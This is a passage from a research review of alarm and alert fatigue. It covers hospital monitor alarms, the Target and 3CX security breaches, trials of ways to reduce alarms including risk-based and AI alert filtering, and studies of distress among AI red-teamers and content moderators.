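| The Boston Globe's count of deaths involving alarms on patient monitors | January 2005 to June 2010 | 216 |
| The Joint Commission's database of serious events | January 2009 to June 2012 | 80 |

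The first two counts come from the same FDA database, so adding them would count some deaths twice. The dates of the 566 deaths are uncertain. The Joint Commission's alert to hospitals, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), gives the longer period. But its press release, *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), gives a four-year period, and Lopes gives 2005 to 2008, citing a 2009 article in the same passage. If the figure comes from that article, it can't include deaths in 2010.

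For the Globe's count, ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical technology, searched the FDA database for reports containing the words "death", "alarm" and "monitor", and Kowalczyk (2011) sorted the 216 deaths by cause. In 49, the hospital had reported that no alarm sounded, but the monitor's log showed that the alarm had worked, often at too low a volume. In 25, staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose. In 40, the alarm hadn't sounded, usually because staff had set the monitor up wrongly or hadn't turned it on. In nearly 100, the manufacturer couldn't determine the cause or hadn't finished its review. The count therefore covers deaths involving any alarm problem, rather than only deaths from alarm fatigue.

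The case in one of the reports is closer to desensitization. A monitor at an unnamed hospital sounded at least 19 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms over almost two hours, and staff silenced them without giving the treatment the patient needed. These were highest-level alarms, which nurses usually take seriously. But the report contains no explanation for the silencing, and the staff may have thought the alarms were false.

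Data from Pennsylvania, which Kowalczyk describes as having the most robust state reporting system for medical errors, give a rough estimate of how often alarm fatigue is involved. ECRI found 35 deaths there related to monitor alarms since June 2004. Of these, 28 involved a failure by staff, and nine of those 28, or about a quarter of all 35 deaths, involved alarm fatigue.

The 80 deaths the Joint Commission counted come from 98 serious events, most of them reported voluntarily. In 36, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off. In 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate, in 25 staff couldn't hear the alarm in all areas, and in 21 the settings were wrong; some events had several causes. The Joint Commission also calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but it does so in a separate list without counts, so readers can't check the claim.

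### The accreditation goal

The Joint Commission had already issued an alert about ventilator alarms in 2002 and made alarm safety one of its national goals in 2004. It dropped the goal a year later because it had concluded from hospital visits that the problem was largely solved. Hospital engineers later told one of its officials that staff were disconnecting monitor speakers or taping over them to escape the noise.

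In June 2013, after that year's alert, the Joint Commission announced a new goal on alarm management, to be introduced in two phases, according to ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013). Hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014. Around that time, Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues surveyed all 39 nurses in a heart-transplant and cardiac intensive-care unit that still had no policy on managing alarms. Only about half agreed that staff recognised lethal alarms quickly and acted immediately (*Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, 2015).

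The Joint Commission kept its alarm goal when it replaced its old safety goals with the National Performance Goals in January 2026, a change that added no new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). The alarm goal, now numbered NPG.01.05.01 in The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), requires hospitals to identify their most important alarms, taking into account the risk to patients and whether an alarm only adds noise. Hospitals must also have written policies on who may change or disable alarms and when, and on how staff monitor and respond to them.

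These rules address the confusion over who could switch off the crisis alarm at Massachusetts General. But they don't require hospitals to reduce the number of alarms or measure how quickly staff respond, so a hospital could comply without knowing whether its nurses had become less responsive.

### The Target breach

In November 2013, hackers used a refrigeration contractor's login details to enter the network of Target, an American retail chain. They installed software on the cash registers to copy customers' card numbers, and on 30 November began installing more software to send the numbers out. Target's new detection system, made by the security company FireEye, raised an alert each time. Target's analysts in Bangalore flagged the first alert to the security operations centre in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2014), but staff there didn't stop the attack.

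More alerts followed on 2 December, the day the hackers began transferring the data out. Target started to investigate only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December, and it confirmed the breach three days later. By then the hackers had taken about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

Target denied that its staff had ignored the alerts. A spokeswoman said that the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. If so, staff had read the alerts, although overload could still have made their evaluation hasty. Two outside experts guessed that Target received hundreds of such alerts a day. Target itself said only that it logged a "vast number" of events each week, according to Dark Reading's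 *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*.

Some evidence suggests that Target's staff discounted the alerts. FireEye gave them its highest severity rating but the uninformative name "malware.binary", and people familiar with Target's security told Businessweek that staff may still have been sceptical of the new system. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on published accounts, raises the possibility that staff took the alert for a false positive if the system produced alerts often. Nobody has published how many earlier alerts were false, which would be the most direct evidence. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server, so the alert deserved more credence than a single warning from an unfamiliar tool.

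Target's security team had turned off a function that would have deleted the malicious software automatically, so a person had to make the decision. The same outside experts said most FireEye customers turned it off, because false detections could halt email and web traffic. The manager of the security operations centre had left in October, and the post was vacant. The analysts in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it, so nothing suggests that they were fatigued. The failure came after the escalation, and unclear authority in Minneapolis may have contributed.

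Banks that sued Target offered another explanation, alleging that it put off responding to alerts in favour of Cyber Monday, the big online sales day on 2 December, according to CU Times' *Court Doc Claims Target Delayed Breach Alerts* (2015). They also alleged that an employee had recognised that someone was using one account to access every register in a store. If the banks were right, staff understood at least one warning. None of the published evidence suggests that analysts had come to see card theft as less serious.

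### The 3CX compromise

The 2023 attack on 3CX, a company that makes phone software for businesses, is a clearer example of people discounting an alarm. Hackers linked to North Korea hid malicious code in updates to 3CX's desktop app. From about 22 March, customers wrote on 3CX's support forum that security software from SentinelOne was flagging the app. Several suspected a false alarm, and 3CX's support staff referred customers to SentinelOne. On 29 March another security company, CrowdStrike, publicly reported that the app was part of an attack.

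The customers had noticed the alerts and had time to discuss them, so overload is a poor explanation. They doubted the alerts because the app came from a supplier they trusted and carried its genuine digital signature, and because security products sometimes flag legitimate software. The doubt was reasonable at first but should have weakened as more customers reported the same detection. Responsibility was also unclear. 3CX was best placed to check its own software, but its support staff passed the question to the company that had raised the alarm.

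### Limits of case reports

An investigation usually starts with a death or a theft and works backwards to the alarm. Such investigations can't show how dangerous it is to ignore alarms, because nobody investigates the ignored alarms that did no harm. If 100 hospitals each ignore 100,000 alarms a year and ten patients die as a result, that is one death per million ignored alarms. If the hospitals each ignored only 1,000 alarms and ten patients still died, ignoring an alarm would be 100 times as dangerous, but investigators would have the same ten cases to study.

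Investigators also know which alarm mattered. Businessweek's reporters wrote that Target's alerts should have been "impossible to miss", but the analysts had to judge them without knowing about the theft. Kowalczyk, in an article for other journalists about her method, advises that a hospital where an alarm sounded and nobody responded probably has desensitized nurses, even if it denies that fatigue played a part. That inference would wrongly include nurses who didn't respond because they were busy saving another patient.

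The people who supply the explanations often have a stake in them. Hospitals initially tended to blame the monitor, while manufacturers almost always concluded that it had worked and staff were at fault. Target was facing more than 90 lawsuits when it described its team's decision. Nurses may also find it easier to tell an investigator that they didn't hear an alarm than that they heard it and didn't respond.

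The death counts could be too low or too high. ECRI believes that hospitals report far too few cases, and found 13 deaths in its own files that weren't among the Globe's 216. But many of the patients in Pennsylvania were old and very ill, and an ECRI analyst said it was unclear whether a faster response would have saved them.

Even a thorough investigation of one death can't show that staff had become less responsive, because that requires a comparison with how they responded earlier. Investigators would have needed to know how often the ten nurses at Massachusetts General had answered the same two beeps in previous months, when nobody died.

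## Trials of ways to reduce alarms and restore attention

Hospitals and security teams have tried many remedies for alarm fatigue. A remedy can succeed by reducing the number of alarms, improving how staff respond to the alarms that remain, or preventing harm to patients (or stopping more intruders). Reducing alarms doesn't guarantee either of the other two results, since disconnecting a ward's monitors would also reduce alarms.

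Researchers have mostly measured whether alarms decreased, rather than whether staff attention recovered. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found eight studies up to April 2015 that tested practical ways to reduce alarms from patient monitors. Only two used random assignment. Five checked whether the change was safe, and the review lists no response times for any of the eight. Later evidence has similar gaps. MedTech Intelligence quotes a later review that found few studies linking a change in the number of alarms to outcomes for nurses or patients. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, which covers nine studies from 2021 to 2025, mentions no randomised trials among them.

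### How hospitals reduce alarms

The simplest measure is to widen the alarm limits. If a monitor alarms whenever blood oxygen falls below 90%, lowering the limit to 88% prevents alarms for patients whose levels hover around 89%. Those alarms were correct, so widening the limits reduces non-actionable alarms, not false ones.

A delay makes the monitor wait a few seconds and stay silent if the value recovers in the meantime. In the Dutch newborn unit that Joshi and colleagues studied, half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, so waiting another ten seconds would have prevented about half of them. However, every remaining alarm would sound ten seconds later.

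Nurses can also set alarm limits for each patient. Someone with chronic lung disease may live with an oxygen level that would be worrying in anyone else, and a lower limit for that patient doesn't put the others at risk. But a nurse has to choose the limits and revise them as the patient's condition changes, which often doesn't happen. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observed 694 alarms in an Iranian intensive-care unit before they trained its nurses, and none came from a monitor with personalised settings.

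Fresh electrodes reduce false alarms. Electrodes are the sticky pads on a patient's chest that pick up the heart's electrical signal, and poor contact can create noise that the monitor registers as a dangerous rhythm. In one study that Paine and colleagues reviewed, wards that replaced the pads daily had 46% fewer alarms per bed. In a randomised trial, disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms about a lost signal than reusable ones, but about as many alarms caused by interference.

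Hospitals can also switch off alarms that duplicate others. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a unit that turned off its alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, because a general alarm for an irregular heart rate already covered it.

### Boston Medical Center

The best-known success is a programme at Boston Medical Center, which Whalen, Covelle and colleagues described in 2014. The pilot ward had 28 monitored heart patients and 87,870 audible alarms a week, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014). The programme cut audible alarms by 89%, to roughly 9,700 a week, or from about 450 to about 50 a day for each patient.

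Boston Medical Center widened the default heart-rate limits and silenced alarms that its clinicians considered insignificant. It also turned heart-rate "warnings", a middle category that had not required a nurse to respond, into "crisis" alarms that did, according to HealthExec's *Boston Medical Center innovation reduces alarm fatigue*. Nurses no longer had to work out whether a heart-rate alarm could wait.

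The share of nurses who found the noise level acceptable rose from zero to 64%, and nurses reported being less tired at the end of a shift. The evidence that they responded better to alarms is much weaker. The hospital's head of clinical engineering told PatientCareLink that staff responded more because the remaining alarms "were all actionable", but this was an impression rather than a measurement. It is also hard to take literally, because each patient still set off about 50 alarms a day, and on the ward in Philadelphia about 1% of alarms were actionable.

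Even if staff did respond better, the cause would be unclear. The programme made alarms more credible, which should make staff less likely to discount them, but it also introduced a rule that staff must respond to every significant alarm. The hospital had no incident reports involving cardiac alarms afterwards. Such incidents are rare on any one ward, so their absence is weak evidence that patients were safer.

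### Whether patients are safer

The clearest warning about loosening alarm limits comes from a 1997 randomised trial by Rheineck-Leyssius and a colleague, which Paine and colleagues include in their review. In a surgical recovery room, lowering the low-oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%. But true low oxygen lasting more than a minute was more common with the lower limit, at 6% against 2%. Some of the alarms between 90% and 85% had presumably prompted a nurse to act before the patient got worse. An alarm followed by a quick recovery can therefore look like a nuisance even if it led a nurse to help.

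The same data suggested that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit. The risk of a delay is that staff learn later of a sudden, severe drop.

In another study in the review, Taenzer and colleagues put oxygen monitors on every patient in a surgical ward, with wide alarm limits and delays, so that each patient set off only about four alarms a day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by almost half. This shows that a ward can have few alarms and still benefit from its monitors. But the hospital added monitoring for patients who had not had it before, so the study doesn't show that reducing existing alarms prevents harm.

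*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes several changes that staff at the Mayo Clinic tested one after another in a newborn intensive-care unit. The team counted the low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves, because 98% of those they had watched needed no intervention. They also measured how much of the time the babies' oxygen stayed in the target range of 90% to 95%.

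| Step | Alarm limits | Delay for low oxygen | New sensor | Alarms per patient per hour | Time in target range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90–95% | 10 s | No | 14 | 50% |
| 1 | 88–97% | 10 s | No | 10 | 47% |
| 2 | 88–97% | 10 s | Yes | 8 | 54% |
| 3 | 88–97% | 20 s | No | 6 | 49% |
| 4 | 88–97% | 20 s | Yes | 8 | 51% |
| 5 | 86–97% | 20 s | Yes | 5 | 50% |
| Follow-up | 86–97% | 20 s | No | 6 | Not measured |

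Widening the limits lowered the rate from 14 to 10. Doubling the delay, with the same limits and the old sensor, lowered it to 6. The new sensor probably had little effect, since the rate rose when staff added it in step 4 and stayed low when they later did without it. Each step covered only 30 patient-days, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The babies spent as much time in the target range at the end as at the start. This is reassuring but incomplete, because a baby at 89% oxygen saturation and a baby at 70% are both out of range. Time in range could therefore stay the same even if the worst drops lasted longer.

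### Whether staff respond better

If overload or discounting causes alarm fatigue, staff should recover at least partly when a unit removes useless alarms. Sowan and colleagues tried this in the heart-transplant and cardiac unit whose 39 nurses they had already surveyed. They changed 17 monitor settings, made the medium-priority alarms quieter and the high-priority ones louder, and gave every nurse individual training. The alarms they tracked fell from 64,500 in the ten weeks before to 49,319 in the ten weeks after. The unit had more patients in the second period, so daily alarms per patient fell by a larger proportion, from 88 to 59.

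The nurses' attitudes hardly changed. Of the 24 who completed both surveys, nearly all still said that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced their trust. The researchers counted a change on any survey item as meaningful only if it involved at least eight nurses, and no change involved more than six. Half of the nurses still wanted more training on the monitors.

The alarm counts make this less surprising. Alarms of the kinds the team had switched off by default, mostly for patterns of extra heartbeats, fell from about 21,900 to 3,000. All the other alarms counted rose from about 42,600 to 46,400, though the rate fell slightly, from 58 to 56 per patient per day. The nurses were therefore hearing almost as many blood-pressure and oxygen alarms for each patient as before. They also received the second survey shortly after about two weeks of training, so they had little time to regain trust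 in the monitors.

The Mayo Clinic reduced alarms by a larger amount, with similar results. The share of staff who agreed that frequent alarms reduce trust and cause people to ignore them rose from 84% before the changes to 91% after, and the share who had seen alarm fatigue delay a response to an urgent situation fell from 37% to 34%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, the share reporting that parents had complained about slow responses fell from 51% to 32%. Parents may have noticed faster responses, or they may have heard fewer alarms that nobody answered.

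#### Software that suggests new limits

Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tried to get nurses to set alarm limits for each patient by installing software on every monitor in a 56-bed intensive-care unit. If a nurse silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour, or if the patient was outside the limit for more than a fifth of that time, the monitor displayed a window where the nurse could change the limit.

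Alarms of the kinds the software covered fell by 4.7%, from 92 a day per bed to about 88. Heart-rate, breathing and blood-pressure alarms fell by 9% to 16%, but oxygen alarms didn't fall. Most nurses rarely or never saw the window, so this small reduction may have had another cause, such as sicker patients who moved less and dislodged fewer sensors.

The survey results look better than the alarm counts. The share of nurses who said that alarms disturbed their workflow fell from 67% to 45%, and the share who had recently seen an urgent alarm go unanswered fell from 44% to 25%. But about half still felt overwhelmed by alarms, and the typical estimate of time spent on unnecessary alarms stayed at 20 minutes per patient per shift. Only 28 nurses took both surveys, so some of the difference may be due to different nurses answering. Ruppel and colleagues didn't measure response times. One of them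 worked for Philips, which makes the software.

Alarms per patient fell by a third in Sowan's unit, but nurses' attitudes in the survey stayed the same. Several survey answers improved in Ruppel's unit even though alarms barely fell. These surveys evidently don't track the number of alarms closely, and they can't replace measurements of what nurses do.

#### Studies that measured responses

Yousefinya and colleagues watched what nurses did in the Iranian unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after six four-hour workshops on managing alarms. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

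The mix of alarms also changed, so this apparent improvement may not mean that nurses responded better. After the training, true alarms, including a few technical ones, nearly doubled from 142 to 267, while effective responses fell slightly from 270 to 245. There were enough effective responses to cover every true alarm before the training, but not after it. Without separate response figures for true and false alarms, we can't tell whether nurses got better at responding to the true ones.

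A cheaper idea is to remind nurses what to do. For *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues put a laminated card under every monitor in one Istanbul intensive-care unit for 15 days. The card prompted nurses to check the monitor and its settings, recognise the type of alarm and document what they did. The 62 nurses then responded 15% to 23% faster, depending on the type of alarm. For medium-priority alarms, their average response time fell from 35.5 seconds to 30.1. Their alarm-fatigue score, where higher means less fatigue, rose from 68.7 to 74.9 out of 84.

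The comparison group was 53 nurses in three other units. Its average response time for medium-priority alarms was 56.5 seconds both before and after, and the spread around the average and several other figures were also identical, which is unlikely for two separate days of observation. The groups also differed a lot at the start. Because only one unit used the card, anything else that changed there during the fortnight could explain the improvement. Bråberg and colleagues cite somewhat better evidence for training, a trial by Bi and colleagues in which nurses reported less alarm fatigue after learning to manage alarms.

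The largest improvement in response comes from a simulation. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, built a 20-bed hospital unit with simulated patients. Sixteen nurses worked there, four at a time, each caring for five patients, both with and without a wearable device that made it easier to look up what an alarm meant. The device was based on methods from military alert systems. With it, the median time to respond to an important alarm fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3.

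McFarlane's group made alarms easier to check, without trying to reduce their number or improve their accuracy. They argue that much of the problem is the work of checking an alarm, since a nurse may have to stop another task, find out which patient it concerns and walk to the room. If a glance is enough, checking is worthwhile even when the alarm is probably nothing. The result therefore fits both overload and discounting. It fits desensitization poorly, because easier access to information shouldn't make nurses respond faster if they no longer think the events are serious. But the sample was small, the lead researcher worked for Philips, and an experiment in a simulator can't show whether nurses would still look at the device after a year.

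### Risk-based alerting

Hospitals can also set alerts to trigger only when several signs of trouble appear at once. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, lists such "multipart rules" among the strategies that reduced alerts in intensive care. Security teams apply a similar idea, called risk-based alerting, to whole networks.

Each suspicious event adds points to the score of the computer or user involved, and an analyst gets an alert only when the total passes a threshold. For example, a PDF reader crash might add 20 points, a new user account 30, and an unusually large transfer of data out of the computer 30. Each event is usually harmless, and with a threshold of 70, none would trigger an alert alone. All three on one computer in one day would total 80 points and trigger an alert. Together, they may mean that malware got in and is stealing data.

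Organisations that use risk-based alerting report large gains, in one case an 80% cut in alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues ran the first systematic test in September 2026 (*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, 2026). They scored alerts on five features: how severe the detection rule was, how many alerts came from the same machine around the same time, how many different kinds there were, how rare the kind was, and how irregular its timing was. They ranked all alerts by combined score instead of setting a threshold, so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time.

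They tested the ranking on eight collections of alerts and knew which alerts in each came from attacks. For each collection, they chose the weights of the five features using only the other seven collections. Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect order. Risk-based ranking averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The most useful feature, the variety of alerts on one machine within an hour, scored 0.87 by itself.

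One collection contained 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. An analyst who could read only the top tenth would have found 43 of the 44 with risk-based ranking, but only about 29 with severity ranking. Risk-based ranking therefore works very well against overload, but it does less to stop analysts from discounting alerts, because 95% of the roughly 919 alerts in the top tenth are still false.

The conditions were also easier than in a real SOC. Only one of the eight collections came from a company's actual network, and even there the researchers staged the attack. The lowest share of true alerts was about 0.5%, roughly 50 times the share in the working SOC mentioned earlier. The best version also used alerts that came later, by up to 12 hours for some features, so it couldn't rank an alert immediately. With only earlier alerts, its average fell to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity.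 No analysts took part, and Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who distrust the ranking might keep checking the low-priority alerts.

### AI screening of security alerts

Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 87 studies that use AI to filter, rank, group or explain security alerts. Unlike a ranking, a filter removes some alerts before an analyst sees them. A common kind of filter learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts are likely to be harmless. DeepCASE groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once, and its developers report that this cut analysts' workload by about 90%. A project led by Ban, who co-wrote the survey, roughly halved false positives on a company's data.

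Few of the 87 studies tested a system in a working SOC. The survey includes one randomised trial of how people perform with AI help, in which Microsoft gave some novice analysts its own assistant. They worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate than those without it. The participants knew whether they had the assistant, and it ran on GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's. The trial didn't test whether the assistant helps people who have been dismissing alerts for years.

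Designers want a filter to remove as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of real attacks it removes below some limit, typically 2%. The SOC in the earlier example receives 5,000 alerts a day. If 0.01% of them come from attacks, about 180 a year are real, and a filter that removes 2% of those would remove three or four.

This trade-off may be worthwhile. Without a filter, the analysts would leave more than 60% of alerts unread, and if they picked alerts at random they would miss the same share of the real ones. But the filter's mistakes are hard to discover. If it removes 90% of all alerts, the three or four real ones it removes each year are mixed in with 1.6 million others. Someone who checked 1,000 removed alerts a month at random would expect to find a real one about every 37 years. A team could test the filter much faster by feeding it known attacks, although that only covers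 the kinds of attack the team thought to include.

Training a filter on past decisions can also teach it analysts' mistakes. If tired or sceptical analysts dismissed some real attacks, the training data labels those attacks as harmless, and the filter may learn to remove alerts about similar ones. A well-rested analyst might have reconsidered, but the filter would repeat the mistake until someone corrected the data.

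### Which explanation each measure treats

| Measure | Explanation it mainly treats | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wider limits, delays and limits for each patient | Overload and discounting | Fewer interruptions, and more of the remaining alarms need action |
| Fresh electrodes | Discounting | Fewer false alarms |
| Removing duplicates | Overload | Fewer alarms, but the rest are no more credible |
| Wearable attention aid | Overload | Each alarm takes less effort to check |
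| Reminder cards, training and duties to respond | Missing knowledge or rules | Staff know what to do and who should do it |
| Risk-based alerting | Overload, and discounting to some extent | Analysts read the likeliest attacks first |
| AI filters | Overload and discounting | Fewer alerts, and more of the remaining ones are real |

None of these measures targets desensitization, and none of the results above shows that any of them reversed it. The studies counted alarms, timed responses or asked about trust and tiredness. To show a reversal, researchers would have to ask staff before and after the change how serious they think known real cases are. Even a clear improvement in response times would mostly suggest that staff had been overloaded or had been discounting alarms, rather than desensitized. If responses stayed poor after a large cut in alarms, desensitization could be the reason,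 but staff might also need more time to learn that the alarms have become reliable.

The closest thing to a treatment is Effron's instruction to judge misdeeds by reason, not emotion, but it prevented an effect that builds up in minutes rather than restoring concern after years of exposure.

Filtering might make desensitization worse. When a filter removes the harmless cases, reviewers find real trouble in a larger share of the rest. They might then stop counting the milder cases, like Levari's students when blue dots became common. They would trust their alerts more but still under-report. A manager who counted only false alarms would see an improvement.

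## Interviews and well-being studies of AI red-teamers and content moderators

Studies of people who work with AI models contain little evidence about desensitization. Most are about whether the work upsets people, and hardly any are about whether they come to take bad behaviour less seriously. There is more research on content moderators, who decide whether posts break an online platform's rules, and on doctors, who regularly see people in pain.

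### What red-teamers say about their work

The most detailed study of red-teamers is *AURA*, by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024). In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did some red-teaming, but only four of those respondents and one of those interviewees did only red-teaming.

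Respondents rated how well they slept and how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts, and described in their own words how the work affected them. On average they slept fairly well (3.46 out of 5), and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 out of 7). People who spent more hours a week on this work slept worse (a correlation of 0.36). These figures cover all 67 respondents, so they may not describe the nine red-teamers, who typically spent 15 hours a week with the material, compared with 30 to 40 for most of the group.

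In the interviews, one red-teamer described reading white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. They call this moral injury, meaning distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's moral code. Another red-teamer found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts because someone else had thought them up. A third didn't feel affected enough to use the support services. The researchers later presented their findings to 14 workers in workshops. Moral injury was among the three problems that participants agreed with least, though only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester.

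Red-teamers also described overload. One said their team was "always overbooked", and another was nervous about keeping up as the volume grew. Desensitization is harder to detect in the study because neither of the two rating questions measured how serious people thought a model's behaviour was.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) discusses red-teaming as a kind of labour. The essay contains no new data, and they note that little empirical research exists on the work's psychological effects. Some red-teamers are employees who may not be able to refuse an assignment. Others are contractors, crowdworkers or volunteers, such as the more than 2,000 people who tested language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Non-disclosure agreements can stop red-teamers from talking about their working conditions.

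Gillespie and colleagues also criticise organisers who concluded that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. People may need help and not ask for it. The lack of visits would be even weaker evidence against desensitization, since someone who no longer minds what they see has no reason to visit a therapist.

Newer studies mostly concern protecting red-teamers from harm. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 red-teamers from companies and universities, partly about what their leaders did to support their well-being. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) and *Locating Risk* (2025) are about warning crowdworkers before they accept tasks with disturbing content, including red-teaming. Such warnings let people avoid material that would upset them, but don't help a manager find out whether those who keep accepting the tasks have become less concerned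 about what they see.

### Early mood surveys

AI developers began asking about well-being before red-teaming was an established job. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant say offensive or harmful things. They reportedly enjoyed it, but the paper's mood scores come from a different task, reviewing transcripts of the attacks. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 questionnaires about how the task they had just finished made them feel, with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

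| Feeling | Average | Feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 | Upset | 0.31 |
| Active | 1.33 | Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Alert | 1.02 | Nervous | 0.24 |
| Determined | 0.98 | Afraid | 0.24 |
| Inspired | 0.92 | Hostile | 0.16 |

Reading transcripts of bad behaviour is close to what incident reviewers do, so the low scores are mildly reassuring about distress, but we can't tell from them whether reviewers became desensitized. Ganguli and colleagues planned to track changes in mood by surveying people after every 100 conversations, but the answers came in sporadically and the paper gives only overall averages. The "upset" score was also so close to zero that it could hardly have fallen. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it, and the researchers sent the questionnaire in the same chat channel they used for instructions and support, which may have encouraged cheerful answers.

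Two surveys at DeepMind had very different results. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021), 62% of people who labelled toxic text said it affected their well-being more negatively than similar work without such text. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the figure was 2.3% of 533 surveys for one task and 6.2% of 209 raters for another.

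Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted responses. Welbl's group usually surveyed each person several times and used that person's most negative answer. Someone who felt worse in one survey out of ten would therefore count fully towards the 62%, but only one of their ten surveys would count towards a figure like the 2.3%. The tasks and participants also differed.

### Acting as an attacker

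In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming can harm people in ways that viewing harmful content doesn't. Moderators look at things other people made, while red-teamers take on the role of someone like a harasser, work out what that person would ask for, get the model to produce it, write up the result and start again. They call this work "interactional labor".

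Pendse and colleagues start from evidence that people who take part in harm can suffer more than those who only witness it. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence they had seen. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers don't hurt anyone, so they also cite evidence that simulated harm can be distressing. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text, which is how most red-teamers interact with a model.

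The paper also compares red-teamers to actors. Some actors who played seriously ill patients for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Actors therefore have routines for stepping out of a role. The paper suggests that red-teamers adopt such routines, for example by using a separate computer profile for attacks and discussing afterwards how the role felt.

Pendse's group argues by comparison with other workers, mainly actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and didn't measure anything in red-teamers. Some of the comparisons are distant, since the veterans had killed real people, and stress during an experiment doesn't show that any harm lasts. The paper's direct evidence comes from Zhang's study and press accounts, including a Boston Globe essay by two people who had done red-teaming and found that it took "a deep emotional toll". Jina Suh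 of Microsoft Research co-wrote Zhang's study, Gillespie's essay and this paper, so they aren't three independent sources.

The paper also overstates the share of content moderators with moderate to severe distress, giving 93.1% when the survey it cites found 34.6%. The 93.1% figure counts everyone who scored outside the healthy range, including people with mild distress.

If the argument is right, red-teamers should feel guilty and distressed, which is closer to the opposite of desensitization. The paper also mentions compassion fatigue, a loss of compassion caused by one's job, which resembles desensitization more closely. An endless supply of new harms to anticipate might cause it in red-teamers, but the evidence for that comes from therapists and social workers.

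### Distress among content moderators

The 34.6% figure comes from a survey by Spence and colleagues, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and 188 completed a ten-question measure of distress that covers anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning. Moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. This link disappeared once the analysis included supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks.

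Moderators' distress did not differ with how long they had done the job. Distress should fall over time if moderators steadily become numb, and rise if the damage builds up. The two effects could cancel out, or moderators leaving the job could hide them. Spence and colleagues note that moderators who say they have become desensitized may be the ones who stay.

An open online survey may attract people who are struggling, so Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study. Daily exposure to harmful content was again associated with more distress. However, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved, so exposure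 doesn't always outweigh the other features of a job.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors for *I've Seen Enough*. They found no clear link between how many hours a day the moderators spent on distressing content and how severe their PTSD or depression symptoms were. This may not contradict the other two surveys, which compared people who saw such content daily with people who rarely saw it. Once someone sees it every day, a few more hours may matter less than how they cope and whom they can talk to.

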